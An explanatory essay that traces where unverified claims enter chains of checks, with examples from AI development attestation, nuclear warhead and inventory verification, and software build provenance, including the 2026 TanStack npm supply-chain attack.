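# Where unverified claims enter AI verification and attestation schemes

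## What it means for an unverified claim to enter a chain of checks

Verification schemes for AI development let an outside party, such as a regulator, a customer or a rival government, check which model a developer trained, on what data, and with how many chips. The developer is the prover, and the outside party is the verifier. The verifier can rarely watch the work in the data centre, so most schemes use a chain of records in which the verifier can check each record against the one before. Nuclear inspectors and software distributors rely on similar chains. Every chain starts with a claim that somebody accepted on another party's word or on an untested assumption. The place where that claim enters is the chain's entry point.

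### A thermometer in the wrong freezer

Suppose a warehouse stores a vaccine that must stay at −20 °C or colder, and a clinic wants proof before it buys. A probe takes a temperature reading every ten minutes. Each reading is a measurement, meaning it turns a state of the world (or of a machine) into a record. At midnight a logging device computes a hash of the day's file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit. The warehouse publishes the hash that night, which makes it a commitment. The readings stay private, but if the warehouse hands over the file a month later, the clinic can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed.

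The device also signs the file with a secret key held in its chip. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key endorsed a particular record. A signed statement about a device, file or process is called an attestation. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the readings with the −20 °C limit on the vaccine's label, and every night's file passes both checks. That limit is the reference value, the known-good value the software uses to judge a measurement.

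The probe is hanging in the freezer next door.

The cryptography shows that the file is exactly the one the device wrote, but the vaccine may still have thawed. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, make the same point about the signed timestamps in their own audit protocol, writing that a valid signature "authenticates that statement but does not establish its truth". *Claimant Model In-Depth*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source logging project Trillian, distinguishes the statement, which is the signed data, from the claim, which is the falsifiable assertion that a reader takes from it. The signature protects only the statement, although the clinic is paying for the claim.

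The clinic has also relied on the chip to keep its key secret and to sign only what the probe sent. A component that the rest of the chain assumes will behave correctly is called a root of trust. The glossary entry *roots of trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), an older draft from an industry standards body, the Trusted Computing Group, explains that users have to trust these components because their misbehaviour might go undetected.

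### Who claims, who believes and who checks

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a scheme called the claimant model for AI. The paper comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others. Under the scheme, the producer of a model makes three kinds of claims about it in signed attestations, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim ties the model to a particular hash. A provenance claim describes the process that made the model and the inputs to that process. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a score on a benchmark.

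How much a recipient must rely on A's word depends on the kind of claim. Anyone holding the model file can recompute its hash, so an integrity claim requires trusting A about little more than whether this is the file A meant to release. A provenance claim requires more trust because the recipient has the model but didn't see how it was made. A benchmark score is somewhere in between. A recipient who has both the model and the test questions can run the test again, which is called re-execution, but one who lacks either must take A's word for the score.

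In the Coalition for Secure AI paper, consumers first decide whether they trust the identity, then validate the signature, and if it is valid they can believe what the attestation contains. The decision to trust A therefore comes before any check, and it brings in everything A signed. The paper warns that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and it expects consumers to trust A less once a claim turns out to be false. It notes that model distributors may validate claims independently, but it gives no one ongoing responsibility for finding out whether claims are false.

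The tutorial it links to, Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model*, is stricter. It uses the example of a company, PhoneCo, that signs its software updates and worries about a thief stealing its key. PhoneCo decides to enter each update's hash and version number in a public log, and phones install only updates they find there. The tutorial points out that this does not solve the problem, because a thief with the key can write to the log too. It recommends splitting each log entry into separate claims and finding someone able to verify each one. Only PhoneCo's security team can say whether a hash belongs to a genuine release, but anyone can look for duplicate version numbers, and an outside security company can examine the update for malware. The tutorial then adds arbiters, who act when a verifier finds something wrong, for instance by replacing the stolen key or fining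 the company.

Trillian's *Claimant Model* requires every claim to be falsifiable and describes two ways of acting on one. The believer can act at once and let someone else check later ("trust but verify"), or wait for the check before acting ("verify before use"). In most of the systems relevant to Trillian, the believer could not do the check itself. When the believer can easily check a claim, the claimant's honesty doesn't matter. For example, someone given the prime factors of a large number can check them by multiplying.

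### What the verifier takes on trust

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines separate roles for checking machines that report on themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal internet standard. The attester is the device reporting on itself, such as a router or a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that protects the software it runs and can attest to which software it loaded.

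| Role | What it supplies | In the freezer case | Who checks the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: claims about its own state, usually signed | The logging device | The verifier, against reference values |
| Endorser | Endorsements: assurances that the attester measures and signs properly | The device's manufacturer | Nobody in the exchange; the verifier confirms only who signed |
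| Reference value provider | The values that count as good | The vaccine maker | Nobody in the exchange; the verifier judges the evidence by them |
| Verifier | A result, such as pass or fail | The clinic's checking software | Nobody by default; the relying party can ask the verifier to attest to its own state |
| Relying party | Nothing; it acts on the result | The clinic | Does not apply |

"Verifier" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, since the party that needs convincing is the relying party. The claimant model uses the word in a third sense, for whoever can establish whether a claim is true.

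The verifier tests the content of only one of its inputs, the evidence. It authenticates an endorsement with a key that it stored beforehand, which shows that the manufacturer vouched for the device but not that the manufacturer was right to do so. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" mostly for components that need an endorsement because nothing generates evidence about them. The policy for judging evidence also comes from outside the verifier, from its owner.

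The architecture also covers the case of the wrong freezer, in general terms. It requires evidence to be securely tied to the thing it describes, so that nobody can trick the verifier into accepting claims about a different and perhaps healthier machine. Whoever builds the system has to supply that tie, because the architecture does not.

### Working back to the entry point

An unverified claim enters a chain of checks where somebody accepts it without checking it. We can find that point by tracing the conclusion back through the records that support it. For example, a clinic concludes from a log file that a vaccine stayed cold. It trusts the log partly because the device signed it, and it trusts the signature because the manufacturer said that the key belongs to that device. Nobody checked the manufacturer's statement, so that is one entry point. The conclusion also depends on the probe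 having been in the right freezer, and the only support for that is a technician's handwritten note, "probe 7, freezer A". A conclusion can therefore have several entry points, and checking one of those claims does not verify the others.

A step counts as a check only if it can fail when the claim is false. Scanning the technician's sheet and signing the scan doesn't count, because it adds a signature without testing where the probe is.

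Some assumptions deserve more confidence than others. Karamuk and colleagues list five behind their protocol. One is that nobody can find two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard algorithm that cryptographers have attacked in public for decades. Another is that at least one of the servers that record when data arrived reports the time honestly. An unverified claim enters through this assumption, because the protocol cannot detect a single server that lies about the time. Karamuk and colleagues concede that the assumption is close to the property one would like to prove.

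Tracing enough chains this way repeatedly turns up the same five kinds of entry point for unverified claims: keys and manufacture, the step from the physical world to a record, human declarations, reference values, and completeness.

If a factory generates a device's key outside the chip and then copies it in, the key must exist unencrypted at some point. Birkholz and colleagues note that some factories protect it only with locked doors and limited access. Encrypting the key in transit requires another key, which somebody had to install securely earlier, and that key raises the same problem. Generating the key inside the chip avoids much of this, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip and not from an attacker.

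The misplaced probe introduces an error at the step from the physical world to a record. Builders of blockchain certification systems call this the oracle problem. *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026) describes it as incorrect data becoming immutable once it enters the blockchain.

A declaration is the prover's own statement of what it has or has done, such as the technician's sheet or a developer's account of a training run. It can be false because of mistakes or wrongdoing. Trillian lists software bugs and human error as well as greed, coercion and stolen keys. Hashing a declaration does not verify it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing companies that fine-tune language models for others, in which the provider commits to a record of every training step. The paper cautions that a valid hash alone does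 not certify that the step ever ran; to establish that, someone has to run it again.

Reference values are the standard against which a chain checks everything else. According to the Trusted Computing Group's 2007 overview, manufacturers take them from a component when it is "believed to be in proper working order", typically after functional testing. A later match shows only that the component hasn't changed since then, so any flaw in the reference copy would still be there. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), also from the Trusted Computing Group, observes that a software hash is meaningful only once it is connected to something real, such as an audit of the code.

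A prover's declaration is complete if nothing relevant is missing from it. If the warehouse has twelve freezers and sends logs for only eleven, the declaration is incomplete even if all eleven logs are flawless. Web security had a similar problem. Browsers trust certificates that link a website's key to its domain name. Only the domain's owner can say whether it requested a given certificate, but owners can't object to certificates they never see. Engineers created Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, so that domain owners could find every certificate that browsers had accepted.

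### Checking a random sample

Often the prover has more records than anyone can check, and the verifier draws some at random. Let p be the fraction of records that are false and k the number of checks. One check misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), on auditing AI-generated documents, describes a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and an auditor with time to check 5. Here p is 0.05 and k is 5, so by the formula the chance of catching at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. The document gets through more than three times in four. The formula assumes the auditor could check the same claim more than once. If the auditor checks five different claims, the chance rises to 23.7%.

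The difference between the formula and the exact figure grows as the sample covers a larger share of the claims. For a 95% chance of catching an error, the formula gives 59 checks, which is more claims than the document has, while the exact figure is 31 of the 40. In a very large archive 59 is right, and the number barely changes between a hundred thousand records and ten million. It depends much more on how rare false records are, and if 1% are false, a 95% chance takes 299 checks.

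Karamuk and colleagues and *ReplayAudit* use the same expression with the letters swapped, so that p is the chance that any one item lands in the sample and k is the number of bad items. A 10% sampling rate then catches at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a lone bad item only 10% of the time. Either way, sampling is good at catching widespread falsification but poor at catching a single well-placed lie. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests that verifiers of AI fine-tuning therefore aim their checks at the threat they fear. For example, to catch poisoned training data, the verifier checks the input block of every training step.

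The arithmetic also assumes that the prover cannot influence the draw. Karamuk and colleagues have the prover commit to all its items first, then use a public source of randomness to choose the sample a few seconds later. A prover that can secretly register several commitments could still publish only the one with the most favourable sample. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample, the prover escapes detection with probability 0.35 in one honest draw and 0.88 with five hidden attempts. To guard against this, they register each audit under a name agreed in advance, with servers that refuse a second commitment under the same name.

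A further assumption is that whoever checks a false record will recognise it. In the fair-trade paper's model, reviewers reject a share of false entries on arrival and auditors later sample the rest. If reviewers stop 20% and auditors sample 10% of the remainder, the system catches 28% of false entries; if reviewers stop 60%, it catches 64%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every false entry they sample. In the warehouse, readings taken every ten minutes add up to 4,320 in a month. The clinic could check all of them against the signed log without finding an error, because each is an accurate reading of the wrong freezer, and someone would have to visit the warehouse to discover that.

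A sample cannot include records that the prover left out. Karamuk and colleagues state that sampling the committed items shows their quality but cannot show that nothing is missing, and they note that election auditors use a separate compliance audit to check for that. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. But when developers use one to prove something about a training set or an evaluation, the proof still starts from a commitment to that data, and the prover decides what goes into the commitment.

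## Reference warheads and opening inventories in nuclear arms control

For most of the history of nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites and visiting inspectors can count. They counted warheads only indirectly, by attributing a number to each missile or bomber. A treaty that limited warheads directly would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object brought in for destruction is a warhead and not a dummy, without learning anything about the warhead's design, which is a closely guarded secret.

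*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons with another party under an arms control agreement. The methods exist as laboratory experiments, demonstrations and proposals. Inspectors have much more experience with nuclear material, and in the early 1990s they tested two states' opening declarations of it, with very different results. In all these cases, the state that owns the weapons or material, called the host, is the prover, and the inspecting party is the verifier.

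### Recognising a warhead from outside the box

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through a warhead's casing and any container around it. Uranium's radiation is weaker, so inspectors may need to probe it with an outside source. Either way, a detector beside a closed container can measure what is inside. But a full radiation spectrum would reveal too much, because it could help an inspector work out the amount and arrangement of the material. Engineers therefore place an information barrier between the detector and the inspector, consisting of hardware and software that analyse the data internally and show only "pass" or "fail".

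One way to decide what passes is the attribute method, in which the two sides agree on properties that any warhead should have and set a threshold for each. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a Russian-built system that tests whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. A US and Russian audience watched a demonstration of the system at Sarov in June 2009.

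An attribute system needs no real warhead for comparison, and the parties can test it on unclassified samples. But the thresholds have to be loose, because tight ones would reveal the design. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) argue in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* that loose thresholds let a variety of fakes pass. A 3 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three tests above.

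The template method compares the object with a reference item instead. Inspectors record a radiation fingerprint from an object they believe to be a genuine warhead of a given type, and each later candidate has to match it. The fingerprint can be crude, as in a system from Sandia National Laboratories in the US that uses only 16 numbers, each the gamma-ray count in one energy band. In a blind test, a more elaborate instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory told apart 16 types of weapons and components. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes.

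### The golden warhead

A template match shows that two objects are alike. If the reference item is a dummy, every dummy built to the same pattern will pass, and the host can submit hundreds of them for dismantlement while keeping its real weapons. The unverified claim therefore enters with the first object, often called the golden warhead or golden copy, which the host says is authentic. Yan and Glaser call establishing its authenticity the most fundamental challenge of the template approach.

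Another template measurement can't settle it, since that would need a reference of its own. The usual proposal is to rely on where the object came from. Hecla and Danagoulian lay out the procedure:

1. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a base for intercontinental missiles and pick a warhead at random from one of them. From then on, both sides guard it together.
2. They take it, still under joint custody, to the site where the host will dismantle other warheads.
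3. The host takes apart the reference warhead and a candidate in a room that the inspectors cannot see into, but where nobody can bring anything in or out. It puts each pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the centre of the weapon, in a marked opaque box and the remaining parts in unmarked ones.
4. Inspectors enter and pass a Geiger counter over the unmarked boxes. If these are not radioactive, the pits must be in the marked boxes.
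5. The two sides compare the pits with a neutron beam.

The reasoning behind the first step is that a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. A host that mounted dummies would weaken its defence every day on the chance that an inspector might one day choose one. Hecla and Danagoulian suggest taking warheads from several missiles and comparing them with each other for added confidence.

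If one in ten deployed warheads is a dummy, a single random draw gives the inspectors a false template 10% of the time. With three draws, they get three dummies only 0.1% of the time. About 27% of the time they get a mixture, and the mismatch exposes the fraud. But if every deployed warhead of that type were a dummy, all three would match. Only the argument about deterrence, which is a judgement about the host's motives, rules that out.

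That judgement seems sound for long-range missiles on alert, but it is weaker for short-range weapons. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States and Russia have both declared that they keep all their warheads for tactical-range systems in central storage bunkers. Inspectors therefore could not take one from a missile, and the host would give up much less by putting a dummy in a bunker than by putting one on a missile. Inspectors could still choose at random from storage, but they would have much less reason to believe that what they chose was real. Earlier treaties left these warheads out, and they are the ones Washington most wants to limit.

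The procedure also assumes that inspectors can get to the base. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, the two sides suspended on-site inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia formally suspended its participation in them in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). An unannounced visit to a missile base would now need a new agreement.

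Finally, the host must be unable to swap or alter a genuine warhead on the way to the laboratory. Joint custody fails if the host can distract the guards or defeat a seal, and the closed room fails if it has a hidden compartment. The Geiger counter would not detect a swapped pit, because it only shows which boxes contain no radioactive material.

### A measuring device that two rivals can trust

Even if the golden warhead is real, the measuring device introduces a second unverified claim. The host needs to check that the device will not leak secrets to the inspector, which is called certification. The inspector needs to check that it reports true measurements and has no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass, which is called authentication. Each side wants to examine the device closely and fears what the other might do to it. AI researchers now face this difficulty with monitoring equipment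 for data centres.

Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that satisfied both sides. One US system did measure a classified object with Russian visitors present. But the visitors were looking at a light that the host had built, and Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the visitors had no means of authenticating the system.

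Kütt and Glaser, part of a Princeton group, proposed building warhead inspection equipment from very old electronics, and based their prototype on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a small chip leaves little room for hidden functions. They also consider it implausible that anyone designing the chip in the 1970s planted a flaw useful for defeating an inspection system that did not yet exist.

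The prototype works as follows. A sodium iodide crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and a sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. One of two expansion cards built by the group converts the pulse into a number, and the Apple adds it to one of 256 channels. After 262,144 counts, which take two to three minutes at a typical rate, the program merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins. It then calculates

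χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count in the same bin. The sum grows as the two spectra diverge, and the object passes if it stays below a threshold that the parties have negotiated. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

The group had no warheads to test, so a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine item. The fake was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. After 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores were clearly separate. In later work, Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5 kg plutonium ball 100 times against a template of the same ball. The ball passed every time with a threshold of 30, which should wrongly reject a valid item about once in a thousand tries.

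These results show that an old computer can do the calculation, but it is less clear whether the two sides can trust a particular machine. The argument from age applies to the Apple but not to the newly built expansion cards, and someone has to confirm that the chip in the socket is an unaltered 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy for this, or to establish the age and origin of the parts directly. Trust in the device would then depend on trust in where its parts came from.

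Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed the computer. Their device has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. It sends neutrons through the object and determines their energy from their arrival times, since more energetic neutrons arrive sooner. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in one time window where absorption is strong and one where it isn't, and discards the rest. The inspector sees only the two counts, displayed in binary on a row of lights. Raw detector pulses, which might carry secrets, pass through 15 of the components.

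The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 with highly enriched uranium standing in for the golden copy and 0.482 ± 0.016 with depleted uranium as the fake, a difference of about six standard deviations. The comparison uses two days when the neutron generator ran steadily, because its output varied too much on other days. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested fakes that differ in shape, and they leave the detector, power supply and cabling unauthenticated. They acknowledge that someone could swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and they expect treaty negotiators to settle the question of provenance.

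One partial remedy is to make many copies. The inspecting party supplies n devices, the host takes apart n − 2 of them, and the two sides use the remaining pair. Kowitt and colleagues give the chance of an undetected malicious substitution as 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten devices. This equals the chance that, if two devices were doctored, both would survive. A single doctored device among ten would survive one time in five, so the protection also depends on the parties noticing if the surviving pair disagree. And it assumes that the host would recognise a doctored device when taking it apart.

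### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and then hides it, whereas a zero-knowledge method is designed so that nobody records the secret if the host is honest. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated such a method. Its detectors, vials of gel in which passing neutrons create visible bubbles, need no electronics.

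Suppose the warhead blocks two thirds of the neutrons heading for one detector, so that 400 bubbles form instead of 1,200. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes that detector until it holds 800 bubbles, and likewise exposes each of the other detectors to offset what the warhead will block. When the inspector then shines neutrons through a matching warhead, each detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, the same flat pattern as if there had been no warhead. A different object would leave bumps or dips in the pattern, so the inspector learns that the object matches but nothing else about it.

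The experiment used 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium as stand-ins for warhead parts. The matching arrangement gave a flat result of about 1,191 bubbles. The test easily detected a left-to-right swap and the addition or removal of one steel cube. The evidence was weaker when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one (p = 0.013). Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion for differences that small.

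A dishonest host might prepare false detectors to match a false warhead. To counter this, the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each object. If s of the n objects are fake and the host has prepared s matching fake sets, the probability that all the fake objects are assigned fake sets is 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects from n. For nine fakes among ten objects, this is 1 in 10. If a mismatch also goes undetected 10% of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

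If all ten objects are fake, including the reference, the host succeeds every time, however often the inspector repeats the test, because C(10, 10) is 1. Philippe and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, since their protocol requires at least one reference warhead, such as one the inspector has picked from an active missile.

Physical encryption also relies on a reference warhead. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a mask shaped as the inverse of the pit, so that the two together affect a neutron beam as a flat plate would. In the simulation, about 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with high confidence. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports a laboratory test of a simpler version. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam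 and keeps it there for measurements of both the reference and the candidate. The inspector sees two scrambled spectra and can tell whether they are the same, but can't subtract the effect of the unknown filter to find out what the warhead contains.

Engel and Danagoulian used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two isotopes of plutonium. The system rejected each object with the wrong proportions of the two metals after about five minutes of measurement. A box with the same thickness of metal as the genuine cylinder passed when the beam came from the front, but failed when they turned the objects by 45 and 90 degrees. In a real inspection, the angles should be random so that the host cannot design a fake for them in advance. The reference object still comes from an unannounced visit to a missile base. All of these techniques compare objects with a reference, so they need an authentic first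 warhead.

### Opening declarations of nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a safeguards agreement. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state must send the agency an initial report listing all the nuclear material the agreement covers. At that point the report is an unverified claim by the state. Inspectors can visit the listed sites and weigh the listed material to check that the report is correct. Checking that it is complete is much harder, because they have to look for material that isn't on the list.

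North Korea's initial report, sent on 4 May 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which the country said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the reprocessing laboratory for traces. Plutonium normally contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented as the product, so some of each was apparently missing.

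The analysis contradicted the declaration but could not establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected held waste from the earlier work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency has never been able to confirm that the 1992 report was correct and complete.

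South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial inventory report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that October. It had enriched uranium at a pilot plant since the 1970s, and IAEA member states asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete. Inspectors used the plant's historical operating records to compare the uranium-235 that had gone in with the amount that had come out in enriched product and depleted leftovers. In September 1992, the IAEA's director general reported that they had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

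Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh, then dismantled them all before joining the treaty. In its initial report, South Africa had declared the uranium but not that some of it came from weapons, which the treaty did not require it to disclose. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, examined the dismantling records and visited the shafts dug for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. In September 1993 it reported that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

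In North Korea, a few physical samples showed that the account was false, because americium dating did not depend on the host's records. In South Africa, inspectors assessed completeness by comparing physical inventories with years of records kept by the plant's own operators. Such records are hard to forge consistently, and the government cooperated, but measurement errors add up over a plant's lifetime and could conceal some material. The agency found nothing that contradicted the declaration, but this did not prove that the declaration was complete.

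### Seals and warhead passports

Once the inspectors have accepted a first object or record, they need to avoid starting again at every visit. A seal helps by showing whether anyone has opened a container since the inspectors closed it, though it cannot show whether the warhead inside was real when the container was closed. Yan and Glaser describe a seal made of reflective particles, applied over a weld or joint. The particles serve as a unique identifier and show tampering.

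A hash can do a similar job for a template. In the scheme of Glaser and colleagues, the host stores its 12 secret numbers on a punched card, along with arbitrary padding that makes them impossible to guess. The inspection device reads the card and displays its hash, which commits the host to those numbers. The two sides then measure a trusted reference warhead against the card. If it passes, they accept the hash, and at later inspections a matching hash shows that the host is still using the same template. The scheme still requires a trusted reference warhead, but only for that first measurement.

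Warhead passports apply the idea to a whole stockpile. Pomper and colleagues propose giving each warhead a digital record of its movements, maintenance, components and escorts, drawn from the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already run. The host sends the other side a hash of each entry. If the other side later challenges an entry, the host must reveal selected details and prove that they come from the entry it hashed. A satellite photograph from the day in question may then support or contradict those details.

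*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents software for exchanging warhead data. Each new entry contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed. Each entry also includes a zero-knowledge proof that the update obeys the treaty's rules, for instance that a journey took a plausible time or that dismantlement happened at a permitted site. Because neither the US nor Russia fully trusts the other's cryptography, the system combines a hash function from each country. Generating a proof took about 33 minutes on average, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds.

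The proofs show that each entry follows properly from the last, but not that the first entry is true. For a new warhead, Pomper and colleagues start the passport when the factory hands the warhead over to the military. For existing warheads, the host compiles a baseline from its own past records and commits to it when the system begins. If the baseline is false, later entries can follow every rule and still describe a warhead that doesn't exist. If the host leaves a warhead out, there are no entries for the other side to challenge.

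Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep their databases accurate, since errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and foreign intelligence might spot a false account. The risk of loss or theft does little to deter deliberate falsification, because a host could run its arsenal from an accurate database and commit to a copy with fifty warheads removed. That leaves detection by foreign intelligence as the main deterrent.

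Pomper and colleagues try to close this gap by monitoring the equipment around the warheads. A warhead needs certified cranes, trucks, railcars and guards, and they would put sensors on the equipment and on the gates of storage sites. Hiding an undeclared stockpile would then require duplicating this whole support system, which satellites and other intelligence might detect. They aim for a high probability of detecting a significant violation, rather than certainty of catching every one. The declared list of sites and equipment becomes another opening inventory that somebody has to check for completeness.

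Safety rules forbid attaching sensors to warheads, so the sensors go on the equipment, and something else must link their record to the warhead it describes. A template measurement could provide that link if the inspectors had an authentic template. The golden warhead used to make the template is supposed to come from a deployed missile, but the passport system mostly stops tracking warheads when they leave storage for a missile. Pomper and colleagues left deployed warheads to New START's own inspection procedures, which lapsed with the treaty.

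## Build records for software packages

Software distributors have begun to record how packages are built. A warhead passport contains no such information about the weapon, because it starts when the factory hands the weapon over.

A build turns the source code that programmers write into a package that others can install and run. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists the other inputs to a build as compilers, scripts, machine settings and packages by other programmers. A change to any of these can alter the finished package, and a user who downloads it can't easily tell what it was built from.

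Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts uploads from anyone with an account. A release pushed with a stolen password gets the same signature as a genuine one.

### Provenance, Sigstore and SLSA

Build provenance is an attestation about where a package came from. A build service such as GitHub Actions fetches the source code, follows the project's build instructions (called a workflow) and signs a record. The record contains the package's hash, the source repository, the exact version of the source and the workflow's name. A user's software can then check that the hash matches and the repository is the expected one.

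Most of these signatures come through Sigstore, an open-source signing service that developers now also use for AI model files. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how Sigstore ties short-lived keys to identities that people already have and records the signatures in a public log. Because the keys are short-lived, nobody has to guard one for years. For an automated build, the identity belongs to the workflow, and GitHub vouches that a request comes from that workflow in that repository.

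In trusted publishing, registries use the same identity to decide who may upload. A project specifies which workflow may publish its packages to npm, so it no longer needs a password that somebody could steal. Since July 2025, npm has attached provenance by default to most packages published this way.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades build records. The table follows the definitions on SLSA's *Build* page, and the last column draws on the project's later account of whom the user must trust at each level.

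| Level | What it requires | What it guards against | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Honest mistakes; forging the record is trivial | Whoever supplied the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | The service, and each developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The service also stops builds from affecting one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build | The service |

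The difference between levels 2 and 3 decides how to read the best-known failure of these records.

### Valid records on 84 malicious packages

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to the project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The packages stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed them, then used these credentials to infect other packages the victim maintained. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had documented 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. The attack also reached the software company Grafana Labs, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

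The day before the attackers published the packages, they proposed a change to TanStack's public code. An automated check ran their unreviewed code with too many privileges, and the code left tampered files in storage that the release workflow also used. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release workflow loaded those files. The attackers' code then ran inside the genuine pipeline, took the workflow's short-lived identity and published the packages. The attackers did not steal an npm password or change the release workflow.

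npm accepted them, and they carried valid provenance. The records gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, and SLSA's own analysis of the incident describes them as indistinguishable from the records on legitimate packages.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack learned of it from them, not from its own alarms. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, and the workflow's own publishing step never ran. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

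The worm's malicious npm packages had validly signed provenance, but according to SLSA's analysis it did not qualify as level 3. The level depends on the build platform, and npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Unit 42 mistakenly called the incident the first documented case of a worm publishing malicious npm packages with valid level 3 provenance, and several other reports also gave the level as 3. The attack planted files in a cache that another build used, reached the platform's signing secrets, and influenced the environment of a later build, all of which level 3 forbids.

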